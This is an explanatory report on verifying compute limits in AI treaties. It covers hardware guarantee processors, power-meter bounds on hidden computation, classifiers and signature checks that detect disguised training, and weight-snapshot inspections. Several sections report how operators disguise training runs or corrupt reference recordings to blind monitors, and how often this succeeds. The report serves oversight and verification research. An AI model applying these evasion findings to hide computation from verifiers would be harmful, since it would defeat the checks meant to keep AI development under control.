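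Petrie and colleagues have also proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). This design puts a second "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. It can count operations without double-counting and record a digital fingerprint of the training data. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. A false alarm could therefore destroy a chip worth more than $20,000.

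FlexHEG is unusual because it could support negative claims. If the guarantee processor accounts for everything a chip has done, the operator can show that none of it was part of a forbidden training run. The proof would cover only chips with the device, so it couldn't show that the operator owns no other chips. The guarantee processor is also a single point of failure, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

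None of the three designs was close to use in April 2026, when Ansari reviewed them:

| Mechanism | State of development | Published time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | In use | None |
| Ordinary chip counters | In use, but not secure against the operator | None |
| Signed firmware and attestation | On sale | More research needed to resist a state |
| Location check by signed reply | Basic version built for the H100 | About a year |
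| On-chip compute meter | Design only | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread widely |
| FlexHEG | Design only | "Several years" for strong physical security |

Aarne and colleagues estimate that if leading chip companies started work in January 2027, on-chip meters would be ready between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. Until then, most chips in use would have no meter. Ansari warns that the plan also depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips, which may not last that long.

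### Privacy and security objections

Developers may object that their chip-hours reveal how large a model they are preparing. Egan and Heim's scheme limits what leaves the provider, because the provider needs to tell a regulator only about customers near a threshold. Sharing totals between providers weakens this protection, especially since some providers sell AI models that compete with their customers' products. An independent body could hold the totals and release only the names of customers above the warning level.

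A guarantee processor would have access to much more data, including the model's parameters as they move in and out of the chip. Petrie and colleagues recommend building it from open-source designs so that outsiders can look for flaws. The history of trusted execution environments suggests that they would find some. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's version for ordinary processors. A firmware update can fix some flaws, but if the cryptography built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the chip.

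The political objection to meters that can also disable a chip is that whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from a majority of a group of governments, or from all of them. Ansari says nobody has worked out the details of such an arrangement. It would be simpler to leave out the off-switch. A meter that only counts and signs would still give the verifier its evidence, and governments would decide what to do about a violation.

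That would not satisfy a Chinese verifier who distrusts Nvidia, which designs the chip, signs its firmware and controls the keys. Publishing the design helps only if the verifier can confirm that the chips match it, which would mean taking some of them apart. Brundage and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, include such destructive testing in the highest of their four levels of assurance for AI audits. They consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

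## Bounding the amount of computation with a power meter

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so a verifier who knows how much energy a data centre used can calculate an upper limit on how much computation it did. The verifier can measure that energy with its own power meter on the supply cable. This meter is an off-chip sensor (a measuring device outside the monitored chips), and its readings never pass through the chips' firmware or the operator's software. Engineers could fit one in an existing data centre, whereas tamper-resistant meters inside the chips are still only designs. The difficulty is converting the measured energy into a number of operations.

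### Why energy doesn't fix the number of operations

If every operation cost the same amount of energy, the verifier would only need to divide:

operations = energy used for computing ÷ energy per operation

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, at between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An A100 running at its rated maximum of 400 watts uses a megajoule in 42 minutes, which is enough energy for between 5 × 10^16 and 1.3 × 10^18 operations.

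Four factors multiply together to set the cost:

| Factor | Most expensive ÷ cheapest | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Shorter numbers need less circuitry |
| Data | 1.88 | Circuits use energy when their inputs change |
| Location of the data in memory | 1.04 | Fetching data from farther away costs more |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (an estimate, not a measurement) | Energy rises with the square of the voltage |

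Other measurements also show that energy use depends on the number format. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025), three Nvidia chips did 2.3 to 2.6 times as much work per unit of energy in 16-bit arithmetic as in TF32, a longer format. Newer chips add even shorter formats. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), a Blackwell chip drew about 46 watts in 8-bit arithmetic and 17 watts in 4-bit.

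The data a chip processes also affects how much power it draws. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, had an A100 repeatedly multiply two large matrices. When every number in a matrix was the same, the chip drew about 239 watts. When the numbers were random, it drew about 398 watts and ran 4% slower, so each operation used about 1.7 times as much energy. The matrix sizes and the number of operations were the same in both cases.

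Timing the work may not reveal the difference. *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024) also varied the data on an A100. According to the summary in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), power changed by up to nearly 40%, but the average running time for a given number format stayed the same to within microseconds.

A faster clock does not itself change the energy each operation needs, but it usually requires a higher voltage, which increases that energy. A slower clock also adds to the energy a job uses, because the chip draws idle power for longer while it finishes. *GreenLLM* (2025) measured both effects while a chip processed prompts for a language model. Energy use fell as the clock rose from 400 MHz to about 1,000 MHz, then increased above about 1,200 MHz. The same job can therefore use the same energy at two different clock speeds.

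No simple rule corrects for this. *GreenLLM* treats voltage as roughly proportional to clock speed, but *Joule is FLOP* (2026) found that on modern chips voltage barely changes at low speeds and climbs steeply near the maximum. Assuming a linear relationship between the two led to large errors in predicted energy use. The most efficient setting also depends on the work and the chip, according to *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026).

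### How much undeclared work could fit

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared work these variations could conceal. In their set-up, the operator declares how many operations it performed and the verifier reads the total energy from a meter. The verifier raises the alarm only if the total exceeds what an honest operator could have used for the declared work.

β is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the verifier can't rule out using the power record, divided by the machine's capacity. Capacity is the number of operations the machine could have performed over the whole period at its peak speed in the declared number format. If capacity is 10^20 operations and β is 0.1, the verifier can't rule out as many as 10^19 undeclared operations.

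Two limits determine β. The first comes from energy. The verifier has to allow for the possibility that every declared operation was as expensive as such operations ever are, and that overhead (idle power, cooling and anything else that isn't computing) was at its highest. If the true costs were at their lowest, the difference is energy that undeclared work could have used:

U ≤ [D × (r_high − r_low) + ΔE] ÷ r_min

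U is the number of undeclared operations and D is the number declared. r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, ΔE is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and r_min is the least energy an undeclared operation could need. The limit on U is the energy the verifier can't account for, divided by r_min.

The second limit is the machine's capacity, since undeclared work needs chip time that the declared work left free:

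U ≤ (1 − h) × γ × capacity

The declared work takes up a share h of the capacity, and γ is the chip's peak speed in the format of the undeclared work divided by its peak speed in the declared format. Undeclared work is subject to an energy limit and a capacity limit, and the lower one applies. More declared work raises the energy limit, because it adds to the uncertainty, but lowers the capacity limit, because it leaves less free time. The worst case, with the most room for undeclared work, is therefore the value of h at which the two limits are equal.

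### What the A100 measurements showed

Kimpson and colleagues needed three measurements for their energy formula. One was the energy per operation of declared work, which they measured by running the same matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. Assuming that the verifier could confirm the declared format, they found a range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation for 16-bit arithmetic.

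The chip's idle power, used to estimate overhead, ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts across several states, from cold to just after heavy work. Allowing for a meter error of 5% either way widens the uncertainty to 41.2 watts.

The energy needed for undeclared work was measured by adding varying amounts of extra computation to a fixed load and recording how much the total energy rose. Operations in an 8-bit integer format needed the least energy, at least 0.51 picojoules each.

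With these values, β is 1.16 in the worst case, when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. It can exceed 1 because an A100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. In the remaining 58% of the time, the machine could therefore perform 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations as it could perform 16-bit operations over the whole period. The speed advantage of lower precision can be larger on newer chips. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured about 1,930 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 7,700 trillion in 4-bit, a ratio of four.

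The 1.16 figure is an upper limit, and may be higher than any real schedule of work could reach. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the undeclared work all used as little energy as possible at the same time, and that chips reach their published peak speeds. At the speeds Kimpson and colleagues achieved, the limit would be 0.91. An adversary could still hide at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

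The worst case also obscures where a meter is useful. Putting the measured values into the formulas gives these results for different amounts of declared work:

| Share of capacity declared | β from capacity alone, without a meter | β with a meter and a known format |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.11 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A power meter is useful for checking a claim that chips were idle, since it reduces β by almost a factor of eight in that case. If the declared training run uses 40% of capacity, the verifier learns little more from the meter than from counting the chips. At 70%, the meter adds nothing because the remaining chip time already sets a tighter limit.

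### Re-running the declared work

The verifier can narrow the range of possible energy per operation by re-running the declared work on its own chips and measuring the energy used. Because the re-run uses the operator's real data, the verifier no longer has to allow for every kind of data the operator might have used. Some uncertainty remains, because two chips never use exactly the same energy. Kimpson and colleagues allow 0.05 picojoules per operation for this difference, and with that allowance the re-run lowers β from 1.16 to 0.34.

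That allowance is an assumption. On three more A100s, the measured energies agreed to within 2% to 3%, which would put β at 0.29 to 0.32. Chips from a different generation, or with different firmware or cooling, could differ more. Kimpson and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 picojoules for chips from different vendors, which gives a β of about 0.54.

The larger obstacle is that the operator may have run the chip at a different clock speed from the verifier. Re-running the work shows how much energy it uses only at the verifier's clock speed, so if the verifier can't observe the operator's, β stays near 1 and re-running the work achieves almost nothing. The chip could report its clock speed in a signed message, the data centre could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it from the chip's magnetic emissions, but none of these methods is ready to use.

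Re-running also requires access to the operator's code, data and model. A regulator might obtain these under confidentiality rules, but a rival state would need something like the jointly checked facility that Harack and colleagues propose, which doesn't exist yet.

Kimpson and colleagues reduce β further by assuming that the undeclared work is useful. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value. They therefore measured one layer of the open language model Pythia-6.9B as it processed ordinary text, mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. Each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much. If undeclared work uses at least that much energy per operation, β falls to 0.071. However, they tested only two versions of this layer, and other useful work might use less energy.

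The last reduction comes from the overhead. A chip that has been working throughout can't have the idle power of a cold one, so the verifier can rule out the lowest readings, which brings β down to 0.059. Uncertainty about the overhead accounts for about 70% of what remains, and a trusted measurement of overhead at the site would reduce β to 0.030.

The figure of 0.059 therefore depends on much more than a meter and a second run. The verifier must also observe clock speed and memory use, its chips must closely match the operator's, and the assumption about how much energy undeclared work uses must hold.

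Assuming instead that undeclared work uses 16-bit arithmetic lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66 without re-running, and from 0.34 to 0.23 with it. Kimpson and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that nobody could train a frontier model in the A100's 8-bit integer format. It would be harder to defend for the H100, because developers can train models in that chip's 8-bit floating-point format.

### From β to FLOP

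Consider 100,000 A100s running for 90 days. At a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, their capacity is:

100,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 operations

Multiplying this by β gives the undeclared computation that the verifier can't exclude. The last column shows roughly how large a cluster can be before that amount reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP over the same 90 days.

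| What the verifier has | β | Undeclared operations on 100,000 A100s | Largest cluster that stays below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter and known format | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 3,500 chips |
| Re-running as well, with the clock observed | 0.34 | 8.2 × 10^25 | 12,000 chips |
| All the restrictions above | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 70,000 chips |
| A trusted overhead measurement as well | 0.030 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 137,000 chips |

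Even at the tightly restricted value of 0.059, the undeclared operations could train a model above the European threshold if they all went into it. For the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the largest cluster at that value would be about 7,000 A100s, equivalent to 2,200 H100s.

Metering for longer averages out random errors in the meter, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation that could go undeclared. Because β is a share of capacity, that amount grows with every day of operation and as operators add chips, while the legal thresholds stay fixed.

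These totals are hardware operations, so they include recomputation, which the European rules leave out. If the undeclared work was a training run that recomputed the whole forward pass, the 1.4 × 10^25 operations would amount to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, still over the threshold. Some of the operations might also be integer operations, which aren't strictly FLOP, although President Biden's order counted them too.

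### What the calculation takes for granted

The formulas assume a perfect meter on the supply cable, but Kimpson and colleagues read the chip's internal energy counter. Nvidia doesn't publish that counter's accuracy for the A100, so they used the 5% tolerance from its documentation for much older chips. The A100's related power reading covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, and it is unclear whether the energy counter has the same gaps. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) compared Nvidia's built-in sensors with an external meter and proposed a standard procedure for measuring accurately with them. An external meter would avoid those gaps, but it would also pick up cooling and losses in power conversion, which would increase the uncertainty in overhead and therefore β.

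The calculation also assumes that the operator did at least the work it declared. If it didn't, the energy that the verifier attributed to that work could have been used for something else. A power meter can't show whether the declared work took place, so the verifier needs another check, possibly re-running samples of the work.

The measurements cover only one chip model, and the data centre that hosted the tests didn't let the researchers control the clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz throughout the tests of declared work. The figure of 1.16 therefore leaves out most of the effect of voltage, and an operator who could choose the clock speed could raise the figure. On an A100 the figure could never exceed 2, because an otherwise idle chip could do no more than that in 8-bit arithmetic.

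Kimpson and colleagues also don't offer a formula for a whole data centre, so multiplying their result by 100,000 chips is only an illustration. Chips in a data centre share power and cooling equipment, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work between them.

The bound could also be tighter than these results suggest, because it uses only total energy. Real chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily fast, and their clocks follow control rules. A verifier who modelled these constraints could probably rule out more undeclared work by examining how power varied over time. The same readings might also help identify the type of work the chips were doing.

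## Telling training from other work

A data centre's total energy use puts only a loose limit on how much computation its chips did. Changes in its power use over time can also show what kind of work the chips were doing, because training and inference use them differently.

### Why training has a rhythm

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips run a forward and a backward pass on a batch of examples, then update the model's weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the weight update was the clearest sign of training in the current a chip draws. During the update, the chip mostly moves numbers to and from memory and does little arithmetic, so its power dips briefly.

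A second sign of a large training run is that the whole site's power rises and falls with each training step. Each chip processes its own share of the batch, and the chips then have to combine their results before any of them can start the next step. They do little arithmetic during this exchange, so they draw less power. Every step waits for the slowest chip, which keeps all the chips in the same cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model based on published measurements, in which the cycle takes about a second, calculation fills 55% to 80% of it, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange.

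Inference lacks this shared rhythm. A chip first processes the user's prompt, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, mostly waiting for data from memory. A busy service adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so its power use fluctuates irregularly.

How hard a chip is working doesn't show whether it is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and measured the ratio of arithmetic to data fetched from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio was in the range typical of training. They also argue that energy use reveals training, because training on a token takes three times as much computation as just processing it. But a verifier doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed, and a chip can be as busy processing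 prompts as it is in training, so the detector has to use the pattern of activity over time.

### Two ways to build a detector

A verifier can build a classifier that recognises training, or a detector that recognises the operator's declared work and flags everything else. Kimpson (2026) calls the second design a signature check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

| | Classifier | Signature check |
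|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Is this training? | Is this the declared work? |
| Examples it needs | Training, inference and other work | Every kind of declared work |
| Usual place to record them | The verifier's own chips | The operator's chips |
| Response to an undeclared physics simulation | Should ignore it | Should raise an alarm |
| Main weakness | Work unlike its examples | Missing or corrupted recordings |

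The signature check is in principle harder to fool than a classifier, because hidden training has to resemble a particular declared job rather than just look unlike training. But the check requires the operator to declare everything it runs and the verifier to record all of it.

### Classifiers that use counters and current

When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud settings. Nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

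Rahman and Tajdari distinguished training from other work using the counters already on Nvidia's chips. They read nine of them once a second, including load, memory use, power, temperature and clock speed. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip types, from a laptop chip to the B200, and covered training, inference and other work such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, classified 30-second stretches of readings as training or non-training with 98.2% accuracy. When the researchers left one chip type out of the examples and tested on it, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. However, classifiers built on examples from a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

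The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the stretches without training. At that rate, a chip running only inference would produce about 88 false flags a day, so a verifier could not treat each flag as a violation.

Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training using 20 families of methods over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. It detected every disguise it had seen before. Detection averaged 92% for unfamiliar disguises, but only 43% to 87% for the hardest group, where the operator knew how the previous version of the classifier worked. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, with detection rates of 99.6% or more.

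All these results depend on readings that have not been falsified, so Rahman and Tajdari assume protection against tampering that today's counters lack. A power meter at the wall could detect some of what the counters miss. On a desktop computer, some disguised jobs made the rest of the machine draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided false readings by clipping an off-chip sensor, a current probe, around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their random forest separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models left out of its training data. They sampled the current 10 million times a second, but accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, so a simpler instrument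 would probably work.

They also made 680 recordings of training disguised by four methods. When tested on each method after learning from examples of the other three, the classifier caught at least 99% of recordings for three methods and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a test for the weight update raised the fourth figure to at least 98%, but caused some extra false alarms on recordings not used to tune it. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

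The inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not token generation, which is a large part of the work chips do when running a chatbot. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, but a five-second recording of a run with longer steps might contain none.

Kimpson tested how well such a classifier works on someone else's recordings. He trained two versions on Gargiulo and Kulp's published data and applied them to his own recordings, also from an H200. The version trained without disguised examples wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt reading as training, but missed one hidden training run completely. The version trained with disguised examples caught that run but also flagged all of the prompt reading. Kimpson used different equipment, and his version of the method reached only 91% accuracy on the original data, so some of the failure may come from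 the measurements. Even so, a verifier who relied on the published accuracy would not have expected either mistake.

### Tracking the rhythm of a whole site

Putting a probe on every chip would require a lot of equipment. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter on a site's electricity supply could detect the once-a-second rhythm instead. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated a site where a large training run takes 90% of the AI power and several small training jobs share the rest. For comparison, they replaced the large run with inference.

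The rhythm isn't perfectly steady. Overheating chips and congested network links slow the steps for seconds or hours, which shifts the frequency. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the frequency wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a better method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It works in three stages:

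1. Cut five minutes of readings into overlapping slices of 16 seconds.
2. In each slice, measure how strongly power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. The contrast of a frequency is the logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that slice.
3. Find the path through the slices that collects the most contrast, with a penalty for changing frequency.

The score of the best path is:

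score = (total contrast − total frequency steps moved) ÷ number of slices

One frequency step is 0.0625 cycles a second. Training scores high because a strong line continues from slice to slice, even if it drifts. Inference also produces strong frequencies, but they don't form a smooth path. One simulated inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs.

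The power meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the peaks and dips cancel out and detection falls to 32%. Meters that filter out fast fluctuations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising the run, and only extreme forms of one of them hid a large share of the observations. The most successful version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute observations. A verifier can watch for much longer than that, and their method for combining observations shows why it helps. For each observation, p is the share of innocent observations that score at least as high, and the verifier multiplies together the values of:

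e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

An observation with a p of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, while one with a p of 1 gives a factor of one half. The alarm sounds when the product of the factors passes 1,000, so five observations at 0.01 would be enough to trigger it. For an innocent site, each factor averages 1, so if the observations are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below one in a thousand.

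Over a day, this test caught 87% of the best-disguised runs. Watching for longer wouldn't have caught most of the others, because for 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence didn't build up over time.

In small-scale tests with a 30-million-parameter model, an operator using this disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another version of the disguise needed 267% more, and the test caught all of its runs within six hours. At those rates, a run that normally takes 10^25 operations would take between 1.9 × 10^25 and 3.7 × 10^25, and the additional chip-hours would be harder to keep out of other records. The extra compute could be quite different for a frontier model. Better tuning lowered the 93% to 81%, and a formula predicted 163% for the second version, well below the measured 267%.

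The tracker detects any regular cycle, whatever causes it. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues tried three detection rules on five kinds of non-training work, including a repeating non-AI program, inference requests arriving in regular bursts and the cycling of a power controller. Every rule flagged each of the five in at least 97% of cases. The cycle also doesn't show how large a training run is, so if an agreement permits small runs, the verifier needs other evidence to tell them from prohibited ones.

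### Comparing live current with declared work

Kimpson built the first signature check tested on measurements from outside the chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared activities were generating tokens, reading prompts and idling. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual recordings take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so they score higher.

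Kimpson trained the detector only on recordings of declared work, then set the threshold so that it would flag 5% of the five-second windows in a second set of declared recordings. To avoid reacting to single odd windows, the detector raised an alarm only when it flagged three of five consecutive windows.

On a separate test day, the monitor found all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The median delay was 3 seconds. Kimpson's count includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. Across all the recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of each kind of disguised training.

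The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip generated tokens for only 28 minutes and processed no prompts. The monitor raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but with so little data the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour.

A classifier that Kimpson trained on the same chip also found all 188 episodes, with three false alarms during token generation and none while the chip was idle. The signature check's main advantage, then, was needing no examples of training. But it can't tell training from other undeclared work. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the signature check's alarm was on 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarms. An alarm from the signature check is therefore a reason to ask the operator what the chip was doing.

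### When the reference recordings are wrong

The signature check depends on two sets of reference recordings. One trains the detector to recognise declared work, and the other sets the threshold. Both are recorded on the operator's chips, which run software the operator controls.

If a kind of declared work is missing from both sets, the mistake is obvious and the verifier can make new recordings. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

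The result is much worse if the work is missing only from the set the detector learns from. Idle time then looked unfamiliar and scored high, but the verifier had marked it as permitted, so the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786 to let it through. Training scores between 0.66 and 0.71, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes of training. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

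Training in the reference recordings has the same effect. An operator who trains while the verifier is recording can make the detector treat training as normal, or raise the threshold above it. The monitor missed the hidden run most similar to declared work when only a small share of the recordings contained training, and again nothing looked wrong.

The verifier can check for a blind monitor by running a known training job and seeing whether the monitor flags it. With complete recordings, the detector flagged every window of such a job, while the version with the raised threshold flagged only 0.17% of windows. A monitor can pass this test and still miss hidden training. In one of the corrupted versions, the detector flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run. The known job therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training the verifier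 is worried about, and several different jobs would be better than one.

A single recording session isn't enough. In a rough test, a reference based on four minutes of token generation flagged 29% of the same work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run. The verifier should record over several days and have a way to confirm that no training takes place during the sessions. Nuclear warhead inspectors have a similar problem when they use a sample warhead as a template, because they must first establish that the sample is genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes recording the declared work on the verifier's own chips. This would prevent the operator from tampering with the recordings, but the recordings would then have to match work done on a different set of chips.

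### From one chip to a real site

None of the four studies measured a large AI data centre:

| Study | Sensor | Largest system | Who controls the readings | Missing from the inference tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | On-chip counters | 8 chips in one server | Operator, unless the chip protects them | Serving many users at once |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe | 1 chip | Verifier | Token generation |
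| Kimpson and colleagues | Site power meter | Simulated site | Verifier | Measurements of real inference |
| Kimpson | Current probe | 1 chip | Verifier | Several models under varied load |

The single-chip results don't confirm the simulation, because the two rely on different signs of training. A probe on one chip can detect the weight update, while the site meter relies on thousands of chips pausing together. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training cycle changed the power draw by only a few watts. The simulated inference is also untested. Kimpson and colleagues made it fluctuate strongly so that the test would be hard, but a real service might have regular cycles that their model leaves out.

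A hidden run could also use a much smaller share of the site's power than the simulated one. In one test, the detection rules always caught a run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. But a run using 1% of the power at Colossus 2 would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four weeks, and nobody has shown that a meter could detect a rhythm that faint. Separate meters on each row of racks would make a small run a larger part of what each one measures. Grid operators may want a site to install equipment that smooths its power draw, for reasons unrelated to hiding a run. Separate meters would help there too, because the verifier could place them between that equipment and the chips.

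Probes on individual chips would avoid this dilution but produce too many false alarms. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 an hour. Large training runs use many chips at once, so a verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at the same time. This seems promising, but none of the four studies tried it.

### Reinforcement learning

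Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference less clear, because the model generates its attempts through inference. In the synchronous version, as *WAR* (2026) describes it, the model must finish all its attempts before training on them starts. Generation takes up most of each cycle. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), lists measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and more than 90%. *ReFlow* (2026) gives around 80% and notes that generation takes even more when models act over several turns.

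Suppose generation takes 85% of a training run of 1,000 chip-hours. A perfect detector would label about 850 of those hours as inference or other work. It would still detect the training phases, which would disprove a claim that the chips did only inference. But European rules also count generation towards training compute, so a verifier who added up only the hours labelled as training would badly underestimate the total.

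In other training systems, such as *Miles v0.1* (2026), one group of chips generates attempts continuously while a separate group trains on them. The generating chips pause only to install new weights and never perform a backward pass or a weight update. A current probe on one of them would correctly detect inference. If the operator had declared the same model as a public service, a signature check might accept the work as well. The claim that these chips did only inference would be accurate but misleading, because the inference was part of a training run.

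A third arrangement runs generation and training on the same chip at the same time. *CTRL* (2026) does this for efficiency, because generation is limited mainly by memory and leaves computing capacity that training can use. The current would then show a mixture of the two. None of the four detection studies lists reinforcement learning among its training work. The closest result is from a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, in which three detection rules caught between 47% and 100% of asynchronous training traces, but the simulation included no chips doing generation.

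Training still differs physically from inference because some chips have to run backward passes and update the weights. A detector can find those chips, but it can't determine how much of the inference was part of the same training run.

The delivery of new weights might provide a clue. Asynchronous systems can train on attempts from slightly older versions of the model, but only up to a limit. *DORA* (2026) expresses it as:

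version being trained − version that generated the attempt ≤ K

If K is 4, the system can't use an attempt once the model is more than four versions ahead of the one that produced it. The generating chips therefore need new weights regularly, whereas a public service can run for weeks without a change. A verifier who monitored the network between groups of chips could look for these transfers. But public services also load new models, so the verifier would still have to find out whether the outputs went to users or back into training.

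## Matching inspected chips to a training record

A power or network sensor can suggest that a chip took part in training, but not which model it was training. The chip's memory holds better evidence, because a chip can't work on a model without having some of its weights (parameters) in memory. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore proposed a monitoring system in which chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they hold, and the operator would have to show which training run each fingerprint came from.

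### Snapshots, records and inspections

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into shards and put one on each chip. The values in each shard change throughout training and depend on the model's design, its random starting point and all the data it has trained on so far, so two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same shard.

Shavit's system has five steps:

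1. At random times, the chip's firmware pauses it and copies the shard to the operator's storage. The firmware also computes a hash, a short code that would come out differently if any value in the shard changed, and keeps it on the chip.
2. The operator keeps a training record for every run. It contains the code and settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's weights saved at intervals.
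3. The operator reports the hashes from its chips and matches each one to a training record.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from a list of everything the operator owns. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The verifier tests whether the declared run would really have produced the weights behind each hash.

A genuine record contains the model's size and the number of training tokens, so the verifier can calculate the training compute with the model formula. Shavit would also require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate, so the record has to cover the whole run.

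Snapshots might also help identify chips used for reinforcement learning. A chip that only generates attempts would save successive versions of the model in training, which would help distinguish it from a chip serving the public.

Before the firmware can save a snapshot of the weights, it has to find them, and different programs store them in different parts of memory. AI chips also do work such as climate modelling, which involves no model weights, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell which chips should be saving snapshots. Until someone finds one, he would let operators exempt some chips, and the system's guarantee would cover only the rest. That is a large concession, because if an operator with 100,000 H100s exempted 5% of them, the exempt chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, six times the European threshold for systemic risk.

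### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to find every chip that took part in a prohibited run. One chip with a snapshot from the run is enough, so the calculation resembles the one for finding missing chips in a registry. The chance that a randomly chosen chip provides the evidence is:

q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × [1 − e^(−f × T_m)]

The number of chips to inspect in each period is then:

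s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (T_m ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Size of run to detect | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| a | Most operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Time between rounds of inspection | 30 days |
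| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 90% |
| s | Chips to inspect in each round | About 63 |

At full speed, a run of this size needs about 115,000 chip-days, which is 314 chips for a year, or 0.31% of the operator's fleet. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so it has a 95% chance of saving at least one within 30 days. Multiplying 0.31% by 95% gives a q of about 0.3%. With that q, inspectors need about 771 inspections over the year, less than 1% of the fleet, for a 90% chance of catching the run.

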